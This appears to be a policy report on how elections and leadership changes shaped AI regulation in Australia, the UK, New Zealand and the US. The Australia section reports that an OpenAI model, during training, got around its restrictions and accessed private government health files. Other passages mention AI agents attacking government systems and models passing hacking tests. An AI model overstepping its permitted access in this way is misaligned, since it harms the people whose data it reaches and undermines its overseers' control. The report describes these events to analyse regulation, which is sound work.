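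If Labor had lost the election, a Liberal-National government would probably have dropped the guardrails too. When the National AI Plan came out, Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, welcomed the absence of an AI act and criticised the plan for giving unions too much influence. If the Coalition had won and dropped the guardrails, an observer could have attributed the decision to the change of party, but Labor made the same decision while staying in power.

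### Mandatory rules return in 2026

On 15 July 2026 Albanese set up an Office of AI in his own department to design national AI standards and turn them into law (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*). Ayres and Charlton help lead the work, but it has moved out of the industry department, where it had depended on the minister of the day.

The standards started with infrastructure, and would require large data centres to put as much power into the grid as they use and to meet energy and water efficiency requirements, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). The government also promised to protect creators' control over the use of their work in AI training, but did not settle the details of copyright reform. FBC News reported that Husic called giving big technology companies social licence,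 or public acceptance, "sadly doomed to failure" because two decades of self-regulation had not worked. Barrett objected that the announcement gave people no way to find out about or contest an automated decision.

A separate change to privacy law covers a small part of that gap. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must say so in their privacy policies if they use a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. This duty applies even if a person checks the program's output (Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*). Parliament passed the requirement in late 2024 with a two-year delay, so the election and the change of minister did not alter it. It is much weaker than the guardrails, because a general statement in a privacy policy gives nobody a right to challenge a particular decision.

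A security breach then led the government to propose rules on frontier AI. In June 2026, during training, an OpenAI model got around its restrictions and accessed private files on a government health statistics portal. OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it wrote to a general email inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The government ordered a rapid review, and on 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations, which include considering criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules (Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026)).

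On the same day, he announced a new AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties. Frontier AI companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly. They would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety frameworks, the documents that explain how they manage dangerous capabilities (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*).

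These proposals bring back parts of the 2024 plan. The AI act that the government had declined to pursue would have included an independent regulator, and the guardrails would also have required developers to test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities. The new duties are narrower because they apply only to companies that build the most advanced models. The guardrails would have covered an employer using an ordinary program to screen job applicants, but the new duties would not. As with Canada's chatbot rules, an incident involving OpenAI did more than an election to revive regulation.

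### The 2027 date and the next election

None of the new standards is law yet. In July the government promised legislation in 2027, and Neely gives early 2027 as the target. Greenpeace Australia called the wait a betrayal because data centres would not be subject to the new rules until then. A September consultation paper proposed standards for data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for training frontier models, including incident reporting. In November the government did not set a date for introducing the frontier AI bill (EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026)).

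The electoral calendar probably did not cause the wait until 2027. The government was still consulting on the data centre standards in September 2026 and announced the new regulator only in November, so it still had much to design and draft. But the next election limits how far the date can slip. Australian governments normally hold elections for the House of Representatives and half the Senate on the same day. The senators' terms allow a joint election between the second half of 2027 and about May 2028, and the prime minister picks the date. A campaign could start as early as July 2027, so a bill introduced in February 2027 might have five months or less to pass, or a little over a year.

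If the bill has not passed when Albanese calls that election, it will lapse, as C-27 did in Canada. A re-elected Labor government could reintroduce it, though the fate of the guardrails shows that it might not. A Liberal-National government would have less reason to do so, because the opposition has dismissed the Office of AI as unnecessary bureaucracy.

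## United Kingdom: the AI bill promised in 2024 and two changes of prime minister

In its manifesto for the general election of 4 July 2024, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. Labour won a large majority and is still in office, but it has not introduced an AI bill. Keir Starmer's government postponed the law, then planned a broader one, then left it out of its programme for 2026. Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer in July 2026 without an election, abolished the department responsible for the legislation.

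### What the 2024 election interrupted

On 22 May 2024, Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, called the election. His government had no AI bill of its own that the election could stop. It had asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, to apply a common set of principles to AI in their own fields, and had postponed binding rules for the most capable models.

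The Commons science committee had been examining this approach since October 2022 and published its final report in the week Parliament dissolved. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported that the committee wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators lacked the powers they needed. The MPs also noted that the election meant any such law was some time away, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. They asked the new government to report to Parliament every quarter on how well the existing approach was working.

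One AI bill did lapse when Parliament was dissolved. It was a private member's bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, and would have created an AI authority to coordinate the regulators. The House of Lords passed it twelve days before Sunak called the election, but without government support it had little chance in the Commons regardless of the election date. Holmes reintroduced it in 2025, and it again did not become law.

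The government's data protection bill was a bigger loss. Among many other changes, it would have relaxed the limits on decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. It had passed the Commons and finished its committee stage in the Lords, but ministers left it out of the wash-up. They used the time for bills such as the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, on which the two houses had only a few disagreements left to settle. That bill let the competition regulator set rules of conduct for the largest technology companies.

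Labour brought back much of the data bill in October 2024, and it became law in June 2025, perhaps a year later than it would have without the election. The new version also made it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes. The Conservatives had planned a similar offence in a criminal justice bill that lapsed at dissolution. Labour's manifesto had promised the deepfake ban in the same sentence as binding rules on AI models (quoted in Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The ban fitted into a bill already in progress and passed within a year of the election, but the binding rules did not.

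### From a short bill to a broad one

The other half started to weaken within two weeks of the vote. In the King's Speech, the monarch reads out the government's plans for laws at the start of a parliamentary session. The July 2024 speech said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, and the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

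Ministers nevertheless planned a short bill that would have required companies to let the AI Safety Institute, a government body that Sunak had set up in 2023, test their most capable models. Leading companies had already agreed to such tests voluntarily. On 6 November 2024, the day after Donald Trump won the American presidential election, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a Financial Times conference that the government would make those agreements legally binding within the next year.

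In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had wanted to publish the AI bill before Christmas but no longer expected to do so before the summer. Its anonymous Labour sources attributed the delay to Trump's return, saying ministers did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies while the new administration was moving away from regulation. The government's public actions that month fit their account. Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

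American influence is therefore easier to trace here than in Australia, where only the timing suggests it. It was probably not the only cause, because one of the Guardian's sources also said that the government still had no firm proposals for the law's contents.

By June 2025, Kyle wanted a comprehensive bill covering copyright as well as safety, and the Guardian reported that it would not be ready before the next King's Speech. Adding copyright made the bill much harder to agree on. That spring, peers had repeatedly amended the data bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they used for training, and the government had repeatedly removed the amendments. Canada's combined privacy and AI bill had already stalled in much the same way.

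Kyle, who had publicly promised the bill, moved to the business department in September 2025 in a reshuffle that did not follow an election, and Kanishka Narayan became the minister for AI. The bill had already slipped twice while Kyle was in charge of it, so his departure can at most have added to the delay.

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 covered cybersecurity, health data, digital identity and facial recognition, but did not mention an AI bill. Jones notes that the government had spread its digital policy across many bills instead of putting it in laws labelled as digital. Starmer was by then fighting to stay in office, which may have made a contentious bill less appealing. However, the government had already postponed the bill for eighteen months for reasons unrelated to the leadership.

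The UK had no general election or caretaker period between July 2024 and May 2026. Unlike the Canadian Liberals, Labour had a majority large enough to pass a short bill quickly. The US election seems to be the only one that delayed the bill in those 22 months.

### The last weeks of the Starmer government

No written caretaker rule restrained Starmer's ministers in the four weeks between his resignation and Burnham's appointment. On 8 July, twelve days before the handover, three of them answered MPs' questions about AI. The transcript, the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), shows that the government was still starting new work. Kate Dearden, the employment rights minister, said her department had that day opened a consultation on the technology employers use to monitor workers. The options ranged from statutory guidance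 to regulation, so the next prime minister's team would have to choose between them.

Narayan was more careful. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked him how the government's approach to AI might change under the new prime minister, and Narayan said he would rather diagnose the present than forecast the future.

The Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard then asked whether it was satisfactory that the AI Security Institute had no legal power to make companies hand over their models for testing before release. Narayan replied that, as far as he knew, no government outside the United States got early access to models through a legal requirement. Britain was the only country apart from the United States whose officials could test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and it had won that access by building an institute whose expertise the companies valued.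 He asked why the government should change a method that worked, though he did not rule out putting the arrangement into law at some point.

Maynard replied that the testing was weaker than it sounded, because the institute had not been able to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had only interim results for two Anthropic models because testing time was so short. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. But he called Britain's access "very tenuous" and accepted that the government could not stop a company from releasing a model. Byrne had said earlier in the session that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks.

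If officials were still working on compulsory testing that summer, they were doing so for a minister, Narayan, who already doubted that Britain needed it. He kept the AI brief when Burnham took over, gained a seat in cabinet, and remained doubtful about legislation. In Australia, by contrast, the guardrails lost their main advocate after an election. The British handover may have interrupted some work in the department, but it probably did not cause the government to turn away from compulsory testing.

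### The department that Burnham abolished

The handover had a much clearer effect on how the government organises AI policy. Burnham became prime minister on 20 July, and two days later the government published *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet on a large reorganisation of departments. The reorganisation abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created in 2023, and shared out its work.

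| Responsibility | New home | The government's reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector, the AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office, alongside a new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's own office | To drive AI strategy from the centre and speed up the use of AI in the civil service |
| Online safety, telecoms, the Government Digital Service | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Culture and technology are inseparable, and the old boundaries between print, broadcasting and social media have gone |
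| Science and innovation | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | To connect research directly to businesses, places and workers |

The government argued that technology underpins every industry and public service, so it should not have its own department. Putting AI at the centre of government also gave it the prime minister's attention, which the promised bill had lacked for much of the previous two years.

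In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop of the Institute for Government called the breakup of the department a mistake. She accepted that the department had struggled at first to influence the rest of Whitehall, but argued that it had got through the upheaval of its creation and was starting to establish itself. Breaking it up meant another upheaval. Such a reorganisation can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new computer systems, pay alignment and lost working time. Businesses and research bodies also lose track of whom to deal with. If Burnham thought the department was too weak, Dunlop wrote, he should have given it more backing.

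She objected more specifically that the new arrangement separates responsibility for AI from the Government Digital Service, which runs government websites and digital services and includes the government's own AI development team. The old department was responsible for both. Now the AI minister divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the business department, while the digital service answers to a third department. She also did not expect moving AI to the centre of government to speed up its use in public services, since the digital service had struggled to modernise government when it was in the Cabinet Office.

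Some of the disruption she predicted did occur. On 11 September, seven weeks after the announcement, ministers admitted that they had still not decided where parts of the old department would go, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026). *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that Burnham also scrapped Starmer's digital identity scheme in his first week, when he made the announcement, and that experts were divided over the changes to technology policy as a whole.

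AI policy seems to have been disrupted less than other areas. By October the AI Taskforce was at work under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, and reported directly to the prime minister. On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. Disruption may come later, because the policy now depends heavily on the prime minister's interest in it, and Burnham's successor could move the work again within a week. Australia also moved its AI work into the prime minister's department in 2026 and has the same dependence on one person.

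### Calls for a law in the autumn of 2026

While the new departments were settling in, several groups asked for legislation. On 14 September, eight weeks after the change of prime minister, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report described the law on AI as patchy and confused, with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. It also objected that large developers can pass legal responsibility on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot a risk.

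Byrne wrote to Narayan about AI regulation two days later. In his reply of 23 September, Narayan (2026) denied sending cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the week before, and said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". British ministers usually seek colleagues' agreement to a new policy by letter, so the denial suggests he was not asking the cabinet to approve a bill at that point.

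Narayan then told an audience at the Labour conference that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) put this argument to John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating it. A company that trains a model on unlicensed works in Britain risks a civil claim from the works' owners, but the law does not forbid training as such. Narayan's argument also covers only models built in Britain, and the models that worried MPs come from abroad.

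Reports of AI agents attacking government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada added to the pressure, as did the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly. Narayan (2026) set out the government's response on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promising to "legislate wherever necessary" but adding that no country could deal with these problems alone. A statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), gave more detail. Officials were drawing up plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. They had also spent recent weeks negotiating with the companies and the American government to keep the AI Security Institute's early access, which Narayan had cited in July as a reason not to legislate. The institute's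 staff were now testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### A clause in the cyber security bill

The statement also contained the first sign of legislation. Ministers were considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, against AI risks, including the risk that people lose control of a system. Starmer's government had introduced the bill to tighten security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. The Commons had carried it over the prorogation of spring 2026 and resumed it on 14 May at the stage it had reached, so UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists it under two sessions. The later change of prime minister did not delay it.

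A bill in that position was the quickest way for Burnham's ministers to get new powers over AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment that would help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) wrote that the clause would go much further, letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to carry out tests and penalise those that refused. An American developer could be covered as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre used its model. The two accounts are compatible if the clause grants wide powers and leaves ministers to decide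 later, through regulations, how to use them. Canada's online safety bill has been criticised for the same approach. Smith is hostile to the policy, but her objection to the procedure does not depend on that view. The government added the clause at the last stage at which peers could make substantial changes, and she expected a single day of debate to be the only real scrutiny.

Ministers acted faster by adding a clause to a bill already going through Parliament, but they gave up most of the scrutiny that would normally show whether the powers were well designed. A new AI bill would have needed months of consultation and a full passage through both houses, and Parliament might not have had time for it in that session.

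The clause also differs greatly from the manifesto promise. Labour had proposed rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models because of what those models can do, while the cyber bill deals with AI where it affects the security of essential services. On 30 November the government was still promising to pass the bill.

### International agreement first

Byrne's committee, renamed along with the department it shadows, opened its own inquiry in October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then from the companies. The committee reported on 18 November.

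*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, a duty to report incidents and a power to halt a model's release. The committee praised the AI Security Institute but stressed that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a new model or action when the institute and the company disagree about the model's safety. It concluded that Britain might need several measures at once, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, targeted legislation and an international convention.

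Burnham chose to start with the international part. On 30 November he told senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would have four parts:

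- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Two of these, incident reporting and independent checks, are also on the committee's list of gaps. The committee wanted Parliament to close them, while Burnham asked the companies to cooperate voluntarily until governments could agree. He did fund the work, with £500 million in the latest Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

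A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a law more firmly than any minister had before. In a BBC interview on 6 December, he rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release and said that Britain might lose access to the models if it imposed one (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had just called for testing before release to become the norm.

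The disagreement is about whether companies would withhold their models from a country that made testing compulsory. Smith, who shares Reynolds's worry, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of the models they had released in the United States from Britain, and 11 per cent from the European Union. The EU has a binding AI law and Britain does not, so the gap suggests that regulation has some effect on access, but that companies still launch most models on time in the EU. Britain is a smaller market, however, and a company could more easily do without it.

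These figures also don't cover access before release, which the institute depends on. That access is worth protecting because the institute's testers recently found that two OpenAI systems could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours. A company that gives access voluntarily might do the minimum once the law required it, or might share less with a body that could punish it. There is little evidence on this, because no country outside the United States had obtained early access by law when Narayan described the position in July. Australia's plan to make frontier developers accept independent evaluation, announced in November, could provide some.

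The next British general election is due by August 2029. If ministers wait for an agreement at the G20 in 2027 before drafting a bill, they will probably introduce it in 2028 at the earliest, leaving about a year to get it through both houses. Labour's first plan, for a short bill in late 2024, would have left more than four years.

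## New Zealand: urgent decisions under a caretaker government

New Zealand had no general AI bill when it voted on 7 November 2026, so the election could not delay or end one. The vote left the country with a caretaker government, which was still in office a month later. New Zealand's detailed written rules for caretaker periods make it possible to work out who could act if an AI emergency happened before the next government took office.

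### Little AI policy to interrupt

Christopher Luxon's coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First published an AI strategy in July 2025 that encouraged smaller firms to adopt AI and contained no regulations. Three months before the vote, the Greens were the only party to have released an AI policy for the campaign, according to The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* (2026). The Greens wanted a one-year halt to new consents for data centres. Labour promised a policy before the election, and National said it would have more to say.

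Andrew Lensen, an AI researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, told The Spinoff that copying Australia's Office of AI would be an "obvious" move. A caretaker government should not set up such an office, because that would be a new policy.

Most of the AI-related work already under way could carry on. Data centre consent applications do not need a cabinet decision because local councils or a fast-track panel decide them. Nicola Willis, the finance minister, had announced another 8,700 public service job cuts and hoped that AI would help make up for the lost staff. A caretaker government can carry out decisions it made before the election, but it may need to consult other parties on steps that are hard to reverse, which could include dismissals.

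Press accounts of the first month mention no AI decision that ministers postponed. This is only weak evidence that there were none, since departments seldom announce what they have postponed.

### What the Cabinet Manual tells ministers to do

Under New Zealand's Cabinet Manual, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a caretaker government is still the lawful government and keeps all its powers. How far ministers should hold back depends on whether it is clear who will govern next.

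If the next government is clear but has not taken office, the outgoing ministers start no new policy. If a matter is too important to wait, they follow the incoming government's advice, even if they disagree. This rule settles the kind of dispute New Zealand had over devaluing its dollar in 1984. It has less effect when a government wins re-election, because the outgoing and incoming governments are then the same.

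If the outcome is unclear, ordinary business continues. For emergencies, new policies and anything controversial or long-lasting, ministers work through three options in order:

1. They defer the decision until there is a new government.
2. If it cannot wait, they make a temporary arrangement that does not commit the government in the longer term, such as rolling over a contract for a short period.
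3. If that is impossible too, they consult other parties to find out whether a majority of the House of Representatives supports the decision.

A department whose contract for AI software ran out in December could therefore extend it for a few months, but it should not sign a five-year replacement.

Ministers consult in the last case because they can no longer assume they have a majority. According to a commentary in The Spinoff, this reasoning does not apply during a campaign, when New Zealand governments have no duty to consult the opposition. During the 2026 pre-election period, which began on 7 August, ministers could still commission new policy and take it through cabinet, according to the Public Service Commission. The government could have approved an AI measure in October that it would have had to defer in late November.

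Officials normally refer these decisions to their minister, who decides how the convention applies and takes doubtful cases to the prime minister or cabinet. The prime minister has the final say. Ministers also need approval from the prime minister or cabinet before approaching another political party. Officials with their own decision-making powers should follow the same principles, and so should state-owned companies, as far as their legal duties allow.

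The manual sets no penalty for a government that ignores the convention. Neville writes only that such a government is unlikely to be remembered kindly, and gives the example of Robert Muldoon, the outgoing prime minister in the 1984 dispute.

### The 44 days of 2023

After the election of 14 October 2023, Chris Hipkins, the defeated Labour prime minister, stayed on as caretaker until Luxon's government took office on 27 November. By law, Hipkins's ministers had to leave office at the end of 11 November, but recounts had delayed the return of the writ, the document that certifies the election, and coalition talks were still going on. Hipkins consulted Luxon and then advised the governor-general to reappoint the ministers, according to Inside Government's *Caretaker government to continue*. The foreign minister, Nanaia Mahuta, had lost her seat and could not stay, so Grant Robertson took over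 foreign affairs during the war in Gaza.

The government issued statements on the war only after consulting the likely next government, and its response was relatively slow and cautious, according to The Spinoff's *This is what your government is not doing*. The convention allowed ministers to respond to an international crisis, but they faced less public scrutiny than usual because MPs could not question them while the House was not sitting, and the regular press conferences after cabinet meetings had stopped.

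These weeks fell between the manual's two cases. Luxon was the likely next prime minister but had not yet agreed terms with his partners. Hipkins treated him as the incoming leader anyway, and said he was consulting the incoming government on all key decisions. This arrangement was fairly simple because Hipkins's side had clearly lost and was handing over to Luxon's.

### The caretaker government of 2026

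The 2026 result was harder to classify. Official guidance uses the unofficial election-night results to decide which of the two cases applies. Taken literally, it suggested that the outcome was clear and Luxon would stay in office, because The Straits Times reported 67 seats for the coalition in the first count. In the final count on 27 November, National lost two seats and the coalition lost its majority, so the rules for an unclear outcome then applied.

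The coalition now needed the Opportunity Party, which Luxon had repeatedly ruled out working with during the campaign. He said the talks would take "as long as it takes", according to Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026). They were still under way on 7 December, thirty days after the vote. If the caretaker period lasts until 21 December, it will be as long as the one in 2023. The longest negotiations under the current voting system took 59 days, in 1996. Talks of that length would end on 5 January this time.

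Parliament has to meet by 14 January, when MPs can test the government's support with a confidence vote. If there is no deal by then, the political blogger David Farrar expects Opportunity to abstain, which would let the coalition win by 65 votes to 58. Farrar (2026), in *How could there be a second election?*, adds that Luxon could not be sure of getting a new election if he wanted one, because the governor-general could first tell him to hold a confidence vote. If the government lost that vote and another election followed, the caretaker convention would apply until a new government took office, and new AI policy could wait well into 2027.

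The ministers responsible for much of the government's technology work were also changing. Paul Goldsmith, who was not re-elected, was due to leave office on 8 December. Oliver reports that Todd McClay would take over Goldsmith's responsibility for the two intelligence agencies, and Erica Stanford would take over his digital government portfolio. Luxon said that acting ministers would come from the same party as the people they replaced, according to 1News' *Luxon steps in as acting finance minister as five ministers depart* (2026). Stanford would take on digital government when she could not start anything new, and she might not keep the job.

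New Zealand also had several cyberattacks in these weeks. On 25 and 26 November, apparent attacks disrupted a group of regional newspapers and the public broadcaster RNZ, according to an RNZ report published by IT Brief as *Cyber attacks* (2026). A week later, Cimpanu (2026) reported in *NSA urges immediate PQC transition* that hackers had breached a foreign ministry system. It is not known whether the attackers used AI, and none of the reports describes a decision on which ministers had to consult other parties.

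### An AI-enabled attack ten days after the vote

A more serious attack would have tested the caretaker rules. In the first quarter of 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre dealt with three incidents it classed as highly significant, the first since 2021/22 (Mitchell, 2026, *New Zealand cyber agency reports return of major attacks*). Incidents in this class involve key sensitive data or disrupt essential services at nationally important organisations. In October the centre warned business leaders that AI might soon help criminals automate attacks (Sugue, 2026, *New Zealand cyber agency warns AI is reshaping threats*).

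Suppose criminals had used AI agents to break into several hospitals and a payments network at once on 17 November 2026, ten days after the vote. The final count was still ten days away, so a cautious government would have treated the election result as unclear.

| Decision | Who would take it | What the convention would require |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the attack and help the victims | The cyber security centre and the affected organisations | Special care, but no delay, because this is day-to-day work |
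| Disconnect a state-owned power company's systems | The company | Discussing it with the minister, as far as its legal duties allow |
| Stop departments using a compromised AI tool for a month | The responsible minister, or the prime minister if in doubt | Keeping the measure temporary |
| Blame a foreign state and impose lasting penalties on it | Cabinet | Waiting if possible, and otherwise consulting other parties |
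| Pass a law on how companies use AI | Parliament | Waiting for the House to meet |

The caretaker convention would have made little difference in the first hours. The centre, which dealt with more than 1,100 cases in the first quarter of the year, would have begun work on this one without asking cabinet. Officials could also have followed any emergency plan the government had approved before the election.

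None of this would have given ministers new powers. They could have told departments to stop using a tool, but they could have ordered an AI company to shut down a model only if an existing law allowed it. The 2025 strategy had added no rules for this, so ministers would probably have had to ask the company to cooperate. Because a government needs Parliament's authority to spend money, help for the hospitals would have had to come from funds or powers that Parliament had already approved.

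The convention would have mattered most for decisions that could be neither delayed nor made temporary. If intelligence suggested that a foreign government was responsible, for example, ministers might have had only a day or two to join allies in a public accusation, which would be difficult to withdraw. Luxon or his cabinet would have had to approve contact with other parties. Luxon could not yet have known whether his coalition would have a majority in the new House, but Labour's support would have guaranteed him one whatever the final count, so calling Labour's leader would have been the safest choice. Opportunity's support might also have been enough, but Luxon might soon have had to negotiate with that party over forming a government, and each side could have used the emergency as leverage.

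The manual allows less consultation when a matter is urgent or confidential, and a cyberattack involving secret intelligence would be both. This helps a government act quickly, but it also makes it easier for a prime minister to consult too little. Luxon would have decided how much to consult, and because the House was not sitting, MPs could not have questioned him about it until later.

The procedure would have been simpler if the other side had clearly won the election. The outgoing prime minister would have asked the incoming one what to do and then done it. Even then, the incoming leader might have needed a secret briefing before taking office, and would have had to decide with little preparation.

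Alistair Darling, the British chancellor, faced a similar problem after the inconclusive election of May 2010. He kept the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats informed about the European finance ministers' talks. The two parties formed the next government within days, so the new government already knew about the talks whose outcome it would have to live with.

Darling's example shows that a caretaker minister can keep likely successors involved while taking part in urgent international talks. In the hardest cases, keeping rivals informed would not be enough under New Zealand's rules, because ministers must find out whether a majority supports the decision. Darling also knew the date of the finance meeting in advance and had only a few people to call. A fast-moving cyberattack might leave ministers less time and require them to share intelligence that opposition leaders do not normally see.

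## United States: AI orders and rules at the January 2025 handover

A week before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Joe Biden's officials announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, but his officials did not stop the chip rule until May, two days before exporters had to comply. They formally repealed it in November 2026.

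### What the 2023 order required

Biden signed his order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks, ranging from visas for AI researchers to tenant-screening software. Most of the tasks led to reports, guidance or studies. The main exception was a duty on the companies that build the largest models.

Companies training, or planning to train, a potentially dangerous general-purpose model had to report to the Commerce Department. Until the department wrote a more detailed definition, this applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Companies had to describe their training runs and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. They also had to explain how they protected the model's weights, the numbers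 it learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run a copy. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

Congress had not passed a law requiring any of this, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Critics argued that Congress had written the act to secure military supplies, not to supervise software. The next president would still have the act but could withdraw the instruction to collect the reports.

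### What was left after the revocation

Trump had promised during the campaign to cancel Biden's 2023 AI order. On his first day he signed a single document that revoked it along with 77 of Biden's other orders and memoranda. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted four days later that he had also signalled a review of all Biden-era AI guidance. A second order, signed on 23 January, told agencies to review everything they had done under the 2023 order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

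The review was necessary because revoking an order does not by itself cancel the work agencies have done under it. The reporting duty was the easiest part to end. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, proposed a regulation requiring companies to report every quarter. The comment period closed on 11 October, less than four weeks before the election, and the bureau had not issued a final rule when Biden left office, so Trump's officials had no regulation to repeal. The bureau had taken more than ten months after the order to publish its proposal, and a final rule in the summer of 2024 would have been much harder to remove.

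The guidance on agencies' own use of AI lasted longer. In March 2024 the White House budget office had told every large agency to appoint a chief AI officer and publish an inventory of its AI systems. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to test and monitor any system that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The second Trump order gave the budget office 60 days to revise this guidance, and the new version came out on 3 April 2025, ten days late. It kept the chief AI officers, the inventories and most of the testing and monitoring, which now applied to a single category of "high-impact" AI. It dropped most of the earlier requirements on discrimination, and gave agencies until April 2026 to put in place safeguards that had been due in December 2024.

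Two laws help to explain why so much of the guidance survived. Congress had required the budget office, in 2020 and again in 2022, to guide agencies' use of AI, so the office had to issue new guidance in place of Biden's memorandum. Trump had also started part of this work himself. On 3 December 2020, a month after losing that year's election, he signed an order requiring agencies to compile inventories of their AI systems. Biden left the order in force, and Congress later wrote the inventories into law.

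The AI Safety Institute continued under another name. The Commerce Department had announced it days after the 2023 order and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. The institute had no power to compel companies, but in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He did not need a vote in Congress because no act of Congress had created the institute.

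The centre still made voluntary agreements with companies and tested models for risks such as hacking and biological weapons. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing what the department regarded as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That autumn it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The renaming alone is weak evidence of an election's effect, because Britain had removed "safety" from its own institute's name in February 2025 without a change of government.

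### Three groups of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule rested on a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so Trump's revocation of the 2023 order did not affect it. It was an interim final rule, a binding regulation that an agency puts into effect before taking public comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it on 13 January 2025 and published it two days later. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) made the rule legally effective on 13 January but did not require exporters to comply until 15 May. It set a later deadline, 15 January 2026, for a few of the security standards for data centres.

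Earlier controls had mostly targeted China and other countries that the United States regards as threats. The new rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere, with exceptions that divided countries into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Advanced AI chips | Weights of the most powerful closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
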